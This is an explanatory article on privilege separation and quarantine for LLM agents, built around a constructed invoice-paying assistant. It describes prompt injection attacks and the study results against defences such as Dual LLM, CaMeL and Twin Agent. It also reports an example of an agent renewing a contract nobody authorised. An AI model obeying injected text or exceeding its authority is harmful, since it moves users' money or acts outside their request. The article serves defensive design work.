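# Privilege separation and quarantine in LLM agents, and the problem of a manipulated planner

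## Agents, prompt injection and two kinds of separation

Privilege separation means building software so that the part most exposed to hostile input has the fewest powers. In agents built on large language models (LLMs), it usually means using two models. A planner decides what actions to take and never reads outside text, while a quarantined reader handles outside text and cannot act. This design is meant to contain prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in an email, web page or document steers a model as if the user had written it. Banks and accounting departments address a related worry through separation of duties, in which one person prepares a payment and another approves it. The two controls look similar, but they divide different things and fail differently when an attacker gains influence over the party that decides.

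### The agent loop

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets an LLM act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to perceive its environment, keep state over several turns, carry out plans through sequences of actions, and change its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as "search the mailbox" or "make a payment", which the model calls by writing out its name and arguments.

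An LLM agent runs in a short loop. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes the loop used for its own agents. The program runs the model on all the input accumulated so far, extracts a tool call from the output, executes the call, appends the result to the input and starts again.

Take a constructed example, an assistant with access to a company's mailbox and its bank account. The user asks it to pay this week's invoice from a known supplier, for 4,800 euros. An ordinary agent would go about it like this:

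1. The model reads the request and calls the mail-search tool.
2. The program runs the search and appends the supplier's email, with the invoice, to the model's input.
3. The model reads the request and the email together and calls the payment tool, filling in the amount and the account number.
4. The program makes the payment and appends the bank's confirmation, and the model reports back to the user.

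The problem arises at the third step, when the model's input is one long text that contains the standing instructions of the operator (whoever runs the assistant), the user's request, and an email that somebody else wrote. The email is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or tool result that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Nothing in the model reliably separates it from the rest. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the vendor Pillar Security, said in a talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that LLMs process their inputs as a single sequence of tokens, with no dependable mechanism to enforce different privileges for the operator's prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

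So a sentence in an email can work as an instruction. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes an attacker's data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a model has no separate channel for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that developers who miss the differences between the two attacks may undermine their own defences.

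### Two attacks in one email

Now suppose an attacker has altered the supplier's email, replacing the bank account on the invoice with their own and adding a passage that asks for a second payment.

A program's control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Its data flow is which values reach which actions and where those values came from. The user's request implies a control flow of finding the invoice, making one payment and reporting back. The second payment is an attack on that control flow because it adds an action the user never asked for. Changing the account number is an attack on the data flow, because the assistant still finds one invoice and makes one payment of 4,800 euros, but the account number in that payment is wrong.

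The second payment and the false account number call for different defences. Comparing the assistant's actions with the user's request exposes the second payment, because the request mentions only one invoice. It does not expose the false account number, because the user left the assistant to take the number from the email. The changed number is arguably not a prompt injection at all, since it gives the model no instruction. A model that never obeyed a stranger's text would still copy the number into the payment, because doing so is part of what the user asked for.

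The user may not find out quickly in either case. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its closing message to the user left no trace of that action. The other nine scenarios required only one of these conditions. Across all 41, the 464 contestants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, and some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions among the outcomes that contestants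 in the same recurring series try to cause.

### Why filters and training do not suffice alone

Developers have worked extensively on two obvious remedies, training the model to tell instructions from data and filtering out suspicious text before the model reads it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against an attacker who adapts to them. The defences were of four kinds: prompts that mark or repeat the trusted text, training on known attacks, separate detector models that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that depend on a secret the attacker presumably lacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

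Nasr and colleagues gave attackers time to revise their attacks using feedback from the defended system. Three automated methods repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the system, and kept and revised the better ones. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two of the prompting defences had limited the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for tool-using agents, to success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive attacks got past both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed in over 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. On a subset of scenarios used to compare people with software, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the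 human contestants, taken together, in all of them.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They grant that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But all twelve defences try to stop the model from being manipulated by a text, or to detect when it has been, and none takes the payment tool away from the model that reads the email.

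Models have improved much since then. Kurakin and colleagues say that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on new frontier models. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, which tested models from late 2025, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants knew more about the agent's situation than a real attacker usually would. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better again. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's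 own browser agent tests.

That is the best case for relying on the model, but stronger attackers have since weakened it. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Earlier automated attackers had scored zero against both. The same attacker reached 47.3% against the newer GPT-6 Luna without any training on it. A real attacker could likewise practise on one model and then target a company that uses another.

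Kurakin and colleagues report the most recent results. Their automated attacker had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship, withstood every attempt in 66 of them. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in one each. These numbers may not apply directly to the invoice assistant, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' usual protections and the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, which a model may resist less than an obviously suspicious transfer. The study did not test any Claude model, so the result does not contradict the figures for Opus 5.

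In the same report, with 150 tries per scenario, Argon resisted every attack when the attacker was the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87% of attacks when the attacker was Argon itself. This bears more directly on whether a resistance rate can serve as a guarantee, because the rate depends on the attacking model and attackers can upgrade theirs.

The software developer Simon Willison argues in his series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard seems too strict for many uses of an agent, but about right for one that pays invoices, since the attacker can send as many emails as he likes and needs only one transfer to go through. Even a model with a perfect score would not catch the false account number.

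The NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises defenders to limit its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, gives some reason to think this can work. Across five models and six sets of tasks, its attacks beat many defences far more often than fixed attacks did, but some defences, especially those built on system-level principles, still protected the agent.

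Meta has proposed a rule of thumb, described by Willison, for deciding which agents need that sort of protection. Until models can reliably refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The invoice assistant has all three, because it reads a supplier's email, has access to the company's bank account and moves money. Under Meta's rule it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is a heuristic, and Willison objects that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to sensitive systems or private data. But the rule does identify the danger as a combination of powers, which a designer can separate in more than one way.

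### Quarantine and separation of duties

Quarantine keeps untrusted content away from the component that decides what to do. Developers know the simplest version as the Dual LLM pattern. In a quarantined version of the invoice assistant, the planner sees the user's request but nothing from the mailbox. It writes a plan: find the supplier's latest invoice, have the reader extract the account number, and make one payment of 4,800 euros. The quarantined reader then reads the email. It has no tools and returns only a value or a reference to one. The runtime, an ordinary program, carries out the plan, stores the values and calls the tools. The passage requesting a second payment now reaches only a model that cannot make payments, and the email cannot change the number of payments in the plan. The changed account number still gets through, because the plan uses the number from the email.

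Separation of duties means that no single party may carry a sensitive operation from start to finish. In the two-party form, which banks call maker-checker, one party prepares an action and a checker must approve it before it takes effect. The checker may be a person, another model or a program. This control does not restrict what anyone reads, so the original, undivided assistant could still read the altered email, act on both changes and prepare two payments to the attacker. A clerk would then have to release the payments, and might notice that the company owes the supplier for only one invoice, or that the account differs from the one on file. The approval adds very little protection if the clerk sees only the assistant's own summary.

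The two controls also rest on different assumptions. Separation of duties assumes that either party might be dishonest or mistaken, and is meant to ensure that one bad party cannot do harm alone. Quarantine assumes that the planner is sound, and is meant to keep it sound by closing off one route of attack. An attacker may reach the planner by routes other than the email, and the planner is being steered whenever someone other than the user or operator changes what it decides. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a compromised model among the attackers that its defences must face. In the invoice assistant, that would mean a plan that contains the second payment from the start, before anyone has opened the email. This raises the question of what quarantine or a checker can still prevent once an attacker is steering the planner.

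## Splitting the agent into a planner and a quarantined reader

Quarantine adds components for a developer to maintain and limits what an agent can do, so it is worth checking whether an agent needs it. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because a stranger's text can then make it send out private data. This test is about data theft, but the invoice assistant could lose the company's money without leaking anything. Meta's rule of thumb, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which the assistant needs supervision, also covers lost money because its third property includes changing things as well as communicating.

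Meta works through an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which an attacker wants to turn into a tool for forwarding the user's private mail. A developer can break the attack by removing any one of the three properties. Applied to the invoice assistant, the options look like this:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. This keeps out strangers, but the email in the example is an altered version of a real supplier's message, so it would probably get in.
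- The assistant has no access to sensitive systems. Without the bank account it can't pay anything, though it could still draft a list of payments for a clerk to enter.
- The assistant makes no unsupervised changes. The runtime allows payments only to accounts already on file, or a person approves each one, although Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

A list of approved accounts would stop both attacks in the altered email without a second model. A company may need little more if its suppliers rarely change banks and its assistant only pays them. The case for a split is stronger when the assistant has many tools and nobody can write such a list for each one, because the split prevents an email from determining which tools the assistant uses.

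Meta applies its rule to a session, which is one continuous context read by a model. In a split assistant, the planner has the bank account and the payment tool but reads no untrusted content, while the reader has only the untrusted content. Each model therefore satisfies the rule, although the assistant as a whole still has all three properties. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter aim, that once a model has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Whether a split achieves this depends on what the reader can pass back to the planner.

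### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the split between planner and reader and told developers to expect the reader to "go rogue at any moment". The runtime, which he calls the Controller, keeps the two apart by giving each stored result a name, such as VAR1. The planner can use the name in its instructions but never sees the text it stands for. When an instruction reaches the reader or a tool, the runtime replaces the name with the text. The system would handle the request to pay the supplier's 4,800-euro invoice as follows.

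| Step | What the planner sees | What the reader sees | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the payment | The operator's instructions and the request | Nothing | Passes the request to the planner |
| 2. The planner calls the mail search | The name VAR1 | Nothing | Finds the supplier's latest email and stores it as VAR1 |
| 3. The planner asks for the account number in VAR1 | Its own question | The question and the whole altered email | Replaces VAR1 with the email and runs the reader |
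| 4. The reader answers | A notice that VAR2 is ready | Its own answer | Stores the answer as VAR2 |
| 5. The planner calls the payment tool with 4,800 euros and VAR2 | Its own call, containing the name VAR2 | Nothing | Replaces VAR2 with the account number and makes the payment |
| 6. The planner reports back | The name VAR3 | Nothing | Stores the bank's confirmation as VAR3 and shows it to the user |

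The reader may well follow the passage asking for a second payment, but it can only change the text it writes, which the runtime stores as VAR2. If VAR2 then holds a sentence instead of an account number, a payment tool that checks the format will reject it. The attacker's account number has the right format and passes that check, so stopping it requires separate checks on values.

The planner sees even the bank's confirmation only as a variable name. The confirmation may contain a payee name or reference that the attacker chose, so it counts as untrusted content, like the email.

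Willison called his proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection that the separation was meant to provide. For example, a runtime that copies an error message into the planner's input could easily copy part of an email along with it. Having a second reader process the first one's output does not help, since the second may pick up the same injected instructions and pass them on.

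The pattern also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into it. Showing text to the user can itself be an action, because a link or image address in a summary can carry private data to an attacker's server when the user clicks the link or the program loads the image. Willison therefore wants the runtime to allow links and images only from approved sites.

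The mail search raises a more everyday problem. If the supplier sent three messages this week, the planner can't use the subject lines to pick out the invoice, because the sender wrote them. It could ask the reader which message contains the invoice, but then it needs an answer it can see and act on. Willison allowed for this when the reader only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories, since the runtime can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the planner.

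### How much the reader can pass back

An attacker who controls the reader can influence the planner through any answer the planner sees. Information theory limits how much. If the reader must choose one of N possible answers, its answer carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The limit for k answers is k × log₂ N bits. Each character of text made from the 95 printable ASCII characters carries up to 6.57 bits.

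| What the reader returns | Possible answers | Most it can carry | Answers needed to match 40 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opaque reference, such as VAR2 | 1 | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 263 |
| A choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits | 88 |
| 40 characters of free text | 95⁴⁰ | about 263 bits | 1 |

The planner gets no information about the email from the reference, because the reference has the same name whatever the email says. This is true only if the runtime reports success and failure in the same way. If the planner can detect whether the reading failed and react to it, it has received one bit of information about the email.

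The information in small answers adds up over repeated calls. An assistant that sorts 200 emails into eight categories receives up to 600 bits, more than two 40-character notes can hold. If a separate call to the reader handles each email, an attacker who wrote ten emails controls only ten answers, or 30 bits. If one call handles all 200, a single hostile email could affect every answer. So a developer should give each document its own reader and limit how many times the planner may ask about the same one.

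The number of bits an attacker can communicate doesn't determine how much damage he can do. One bit is enough to release a payment if the plan pays whenever the reader returns "yes, this is a genuine invoice". The form of the answer also matters, because free text may let the attacker write the words the planner receives, while a list of eight options only lets him choose among words the developer wrote.

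In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader show the planner only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. The reader can still store free text under a name, but the planner never sees that text. They argue that none of the permitted types can express an instruction.

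They tested this on three tasks where the planner needs some information from untrusted text. For the shopping agent, the reader scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner uses the median scores, which limits the influence of a single planted review. The scheduling agent receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed set of slots, and refers to the meeting description by name without seeing its text. The bug-fixing agent receives a bug category and a list of suspicious places in the code, each identified by a file number and two line numbers. The attack success rate fell to zero on all three tasks.

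The bug-fixing agent also shows why counting bits can mislead. In a project of 4,096 files with 1,024 lines each, the file number takes 12 bits and each of the two line numbers takes 10, so one place takes 32 bits. Eight places take 256 bits, nearly as many as the 40-character note, but the planner sees only numbers. A long enough list of numbers could in principle spell out a message for the planner to decode, so Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists.

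The guarantee from Jacob and colleagues covers only injected instructions. A hostile bug report can still make the reader point to the wrong file, and they don't try to stop attacks that use false information of this kind. For the invoice assistant, their approach would let the planner see the invoice amount as a number and refuse to pay if it differs from 4,800 euros. It would be better to give the planner only a name that stands for the account number, since the planner doesn't need to read the number itself.

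Some tasks seem to require passing a little text to the planner. For a coding agent that must consult outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the reader convert the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. A name made of letters, digits and underscores could then carry up to 179 bits. Willison (2025), in a post that shares the paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is safe, because an inventive attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short. The limit makes an attack harder, but nobody has shown that 30 characters are too few for one.

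### Short hints under a budget

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) test short texts experimentally in *Twin Agent*. They argue that fixed types force a developer to design a new form for every task, and that a form may leave out something the planner needs. Their system allows free text but keeps it short.

The system consists of two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted content, but can't carry out privileged actions. The Safe Agent has the tools but can't see the untrusted content. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint containing the information it still needs for its next action. Because the two agents already share most of their context, the hint doesn't have to summarise a whole document. Hints can be at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark, and the system truncates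 or blocks longer ones. A detector then screens each hint for injected instructions.

Under the strict definition, this planner is no longer separated, because it reads text that a stranger may have shaped. A hint of 100 characters can carry 657 bits, and the Explore Agent may send one at every step.

Hu and colleagues ran three sets of tests with fixed attacks. SWE-bench Lite asks agents to fix real reported bugs in open-source software, and they added attacks to the bug reports in 232 of its tasks. AgentDojo places the attacks in the results that tools return. From DecodingTrust-Agent, they used 60 customer-management and finance tasks. The strict split in the table lets nothing flow back to the planner. CaMeL is a Google DeepMind system whose planner writes its plan as a program before any untrusted content arrives.

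| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict split | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
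| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended agents, and far fewer attacks succeeded against it. The comparison with other defences is less fair than it looks. A planner that has to fix a bug without learning anything about it will naturally score zero. The researchers also gave CaMeL's planner three attempts instead of the usual ten to save computing costs, and they give its originally reported score as about 35%. They did not test the nearest alternative, the fixed types of Jacob and colleagues.

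The AgentDojo average also combines very different results. On tasks in the messaging program Slack, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On banking tasks, the closest to the invoice assistant, completion rose from 43.8% to 56.2%, and attack success fell from 47.2% to 0.7%.

Resisting fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure, as Nasr and colleagues had already shown by breaking twelve defences. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who knew how Twin Agent works and optimised his text against it, with GPT-5.2 and a limit of 100 characters. The Explore Agent forwarded the attacker's text every time, but in single-step tests the Safe Agent never acted on it. Over whole bug-fixing tasks, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all cases.

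When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attacks succeeded. They conclude that the original failures were due to chance, but accept that any successful attack is a security failure. An attacker can also keep sending emails. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. The researchers also say that an attack optimised over several steps was too expensive to try, so the 4.7% figure may understate a determined attacker's success rate.

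As Hu and colleagues raised the budget from 50 to 200 characters, the agent became more useful but also easier to attack, as expected. At 50 or 100 characters, a task cost about twice as much to run as with the undefended agent.

The defence assumes that few short texts can both fool the detector and persuade a modern model. Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent "provides no formal guarantees" and that stronger attacks might defeat it. An opaque reference, by contrast, would still keep the planner from seeing the email even if attackers became much better at writing.

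### The pattern among its relatives

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to limit what injected text can do, the fourth of which is the Dual LLM pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a set of predefined actions and never sees the results | Little, unless the request itself is hostile |
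| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools directs a reader without tools | The values that the reader returns |
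| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Whatever the prompt affected before its removal |

Map-reduce is a special case of Dual LLM, and writing a program is an extreme case of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who controls a file can then do no more than get it classified as an invoice, which they could also do by planting a fake invoice. Context minimisation instead protects against hostile text in the user's own prompt.

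Dual LLM is among the suitable patterns in five of the paper's ten case studies. One of them, an email and calendar assistant, shows that the pattern doesn't stop every attack. Suppose the reader drafts a reply to an outside email using some of the user's other messages. An attacker can't make the reader call a tool, but he can make it hide private information in the draft or write a message that misleads the user's colleagues. The planner then sends the draft without seeing it. A developer therefore has to limit what the reader is given as well as what it can return.

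Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they acknowledge that their patterns work by preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. A company may accept this restriction for an assistant that pays invoices, but it is harder to accept for a product advertised as able to do anything a user can do in a browser.

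### What deployed products do

The security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent program has adopted Dual LLM, CaMeL or the related patterns. Its article, published on its own site and on SC Media, names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Sophos also recommends other controls that companies can use in the meantime, so its claim is worth comparing with what developers say about their own products.

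Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an agent that browses websites, runs code and works on a user's files. Classifiers scan emails, web pages and files for injected instructions before the planner receives them. The planner then reads the content itself, with further checks inside the model. Google has filtered the planner's input without quarantining the planner, and it acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt. It relies on other layers for the attacks that get through:

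- Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to.
- A component called Policy Guardian inspects commands and file edits before they run, using rules for routine cases and a model for doubtful ones.
- An Action Safety Agent compares a proposed action with the user's request and the steps taken so far, and asks the user to confirm actions with a large impact.
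- The user takes over the browser at sign-in pages.

Google's account gives no success rates for attacks on this system, so it offers no way of comparing the layers with a split.

Chrome comes closer to the pattern. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that the browser agent's planner reads web pages and is therefore "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content. Parker says that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design, and Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. The design in effect quarantines the critic, so web pages can't reach it directly, but a manipulated planner still chooses the actions that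 the critic judges.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The components that approve new sites don't receive web content either. The first version had only the second list.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, tells them to treat everything an agent retrieves as untrusted, to give the agent only the authority its task needs, and to require an independent check before it sends funds. It does not propose splitting the agent into a planner and a reader. In one of its examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to renew a contract.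 No attacker is involved, so a quarantined reader would not help, whereas limiting the agent's authority would. The guide does not describe how OpenAI builds its own products, so it is only weak evidence of what they contain.

Google's own accounts support Sophos on the planner. In both Gemini and Chrome, the model that chooses the actions also reads outside content. The pattern has still had some influence on products, since Chrome already isolates a model from web content for security reasons. None of these documents describes the five programs that Sophos names, so the claim about those programs relies on Sophos alone.

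One reason developers hesitate to split their agents may be that split agents complete fewer tasks. In tests, an agent with the strict split fixed no bugs, and CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. The invoice assistant would lose less capability, because it repeats a few predictable steps and its planner can do most of them without reading an email.

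## Deciding when the plan is made and whether it may change

How many tasks a split agent can no longer complete depends largely on when its planner decides what to do. The planner can write the whole plan before the runtime opens any email, or write one step at a time without seeing what earlier steps returned. It can also read the results and plan again, as an ordinary agent does, but then any email it reads may change its next decision.

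### The whole plan first

CaMeL takes the first approach. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that its planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, in which tools and the quarantined reader appear as ordinary functions. For the request to pay the supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros, such a program might look like this:

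```python
email = find_latest_email(sender=SUPPLIER)
has_invoice = ask_reader("Does this email contain an invoice?",
                         email, returns=YesNo)
if has_invoice:
    account = ask_reader("Extract the account number",
                         email, returns=AccountNumber)
    make_payment(account=account, amount=4800)
    tell_user("I have paid the invoice.")
else:
    tell_user("I found no invoice, so I have paid nothing.")
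```

The planner writes both branches before the system checks whether an invoice has arrived, and it is never told which one ran. Whoever wrote the email can influence the reader's yes-or-no answer and the account number, but not the amount or the number of payments. CaMeL also labels the account number as coming from an email, so that a policy can block the payment.

The drawback of a fixed plan is that it has to cover every case in advance. If the supplier has split the invoice in two, or writes that a corrected one will follow tomorrow, the program has no branch for this and will either take one of its two existing branches or stop with an error.

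*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) enforces the same order more strictly. Its planner runs once per request and can use only six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, ask the reader, show something to the user, branch, and repeat. A condition can only compare two values or test whether a value exists. Because the planning language is so small, a checker can trace, before anything runs, which values will reach which tools. If the plan is malformed, fails the check or hits an error while running, the request ends.

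### One step at a time

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes a design called f-secure, in which the planner writes one step at a time and each step runs before the planner writes the next. The runtime hides results behind references, as in the Dual LLM pattern, but a security monitor shows the planner the pieces that come from trusted sources. In one test case, the user wants the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The planner may read two emails from trusted senders but not a third from an attacker.

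This allows more than hiding every result would, but it makes security depend on the list of trusted sources. If the company had marked its supplier as trusted, the altered invoice email would go directly to the planner.

Wu and colleagues state their guarantee as an equation. Let q be the user's request and π a sequence of steps. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. Then

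Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

In other words, an attacker who rewrites every untrusted email leaves the probability of each sequence of steps unchanged.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works similarly. Its planner receives the trusted fields of each result and a variable name in place of each untrusted field. If a search returns three emails, the planner receives three sets of variable names, so a stranger can slightly change the planner's input by sending a fourth email.

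One test shows that protecting the planner from manipulation depends on which fields count as trusted. The task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, and it judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. The amounts counted as trusted because no attack in the benchmark targeted that field. In a real bank account, someone who sends the user money chooses the amount and might be able to trigger the same change.

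A planner that sees only variable names also can't choose its next step based on their values. If the reader's answer to "does this email contain an invoice?" is returned as VAR2, the planner can't decide whether to pay. CaMeL avoids this problem because its runtime has access to the answer and picks which branch of the program to run. A plan written in advance can therefore handle some requests that a plan written step by step cannot. FIDES avoids the limitation as the Dual LLM pattern does, by showing the planner answers that the reader had to choose from a fixed list, such as yes or no.

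### How errors and retries reopen the channel

Both approaches can lose their protection when a step fails. If the payment tool rejects what the reader returned, an error message that quotes the rejected text passes the attacker's words to the planner. An error code keeps those words out, but eight possible codes over ten retries can still carry up to 30 bits. Even a bare "failed" might lead the planner to search the whole mailbox for other payment details, which it would not have done if the first attempt had worked.

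A retry can help an attacker even when the planner receives no new information. When a step fails in f-secure, the planner writes a new one from the same input. Suppose that nine times out of ten the planner looks up the invoice's purchase order before paying, and otherwise pays immediately. An attacker can make every lookup fail by putting a malformed order number in the email. The runtime requests a new step after each failure, and within ten tries the planner has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of writing one that skips the lookup.

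The malformed number is untrusted information, yet it raises the probability of paying without a lookup from 10% to 65%. The equation therefore also seems to need the condition that untrusted content can't determine whether a step succeeds. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that make a tool unavailable, but in this example every tool works correctly.

The systems differ in what they report to the planner after a failure. FIDES reports when a policy has blocked a call, so that the planner can try something else. If the policy depends on a value from an email, such as whether an account is on file, the refusal reveals something about that value. SPA returns neither failed checks nor execution errors, because Girrens and Wang want to stop the planner from revising an unsafe plan until a version passes. CaMeL's planner normally gets ten attempts, so anyone building on CaMeL should check what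 information the planner receives between attempts.

A developer who needs retries can write them into the plan. The program might ask the reader for an account number up to three times and, if every try fails, tell the user that it found none. A hostile email can make all three tries fail but can't add a fourth or change what happens afterwards. The runtime can also show the error to the user, who decides whether to make a new request.

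### Doing what the email asks

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions would always work. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the mailbox and other data are in state d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

Paying an invoice that is known to have arrived is data independent, because the runtime can pass along the account number whatever it is. The task becomes data dependent if the agent should pay only if an invoice has arrived, because it needs a different sequence of steps when the mailbox has none. The designs compare as follows for the invoice assistant.

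| Request | Whole program first | Stepwise, untrusted results hidden | Stepwise, short answers visible | Planner reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice that arrived today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay if an invoice has arrived | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay, query or forward, depending on the email | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do what the email asks | No | No | No | Yes |
| *What the email's author can influence* | Values and the choice of branch | Values, and any failures that cause a retry | Values and the short answers | Every later decision |

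The first three designs can't carry out the request "Do what the email asks" because the actions it requires are described only in the email, which is untrusted. To plan those actions, the planner would have to read the email, and it would then no longer be separated from untrusted text.

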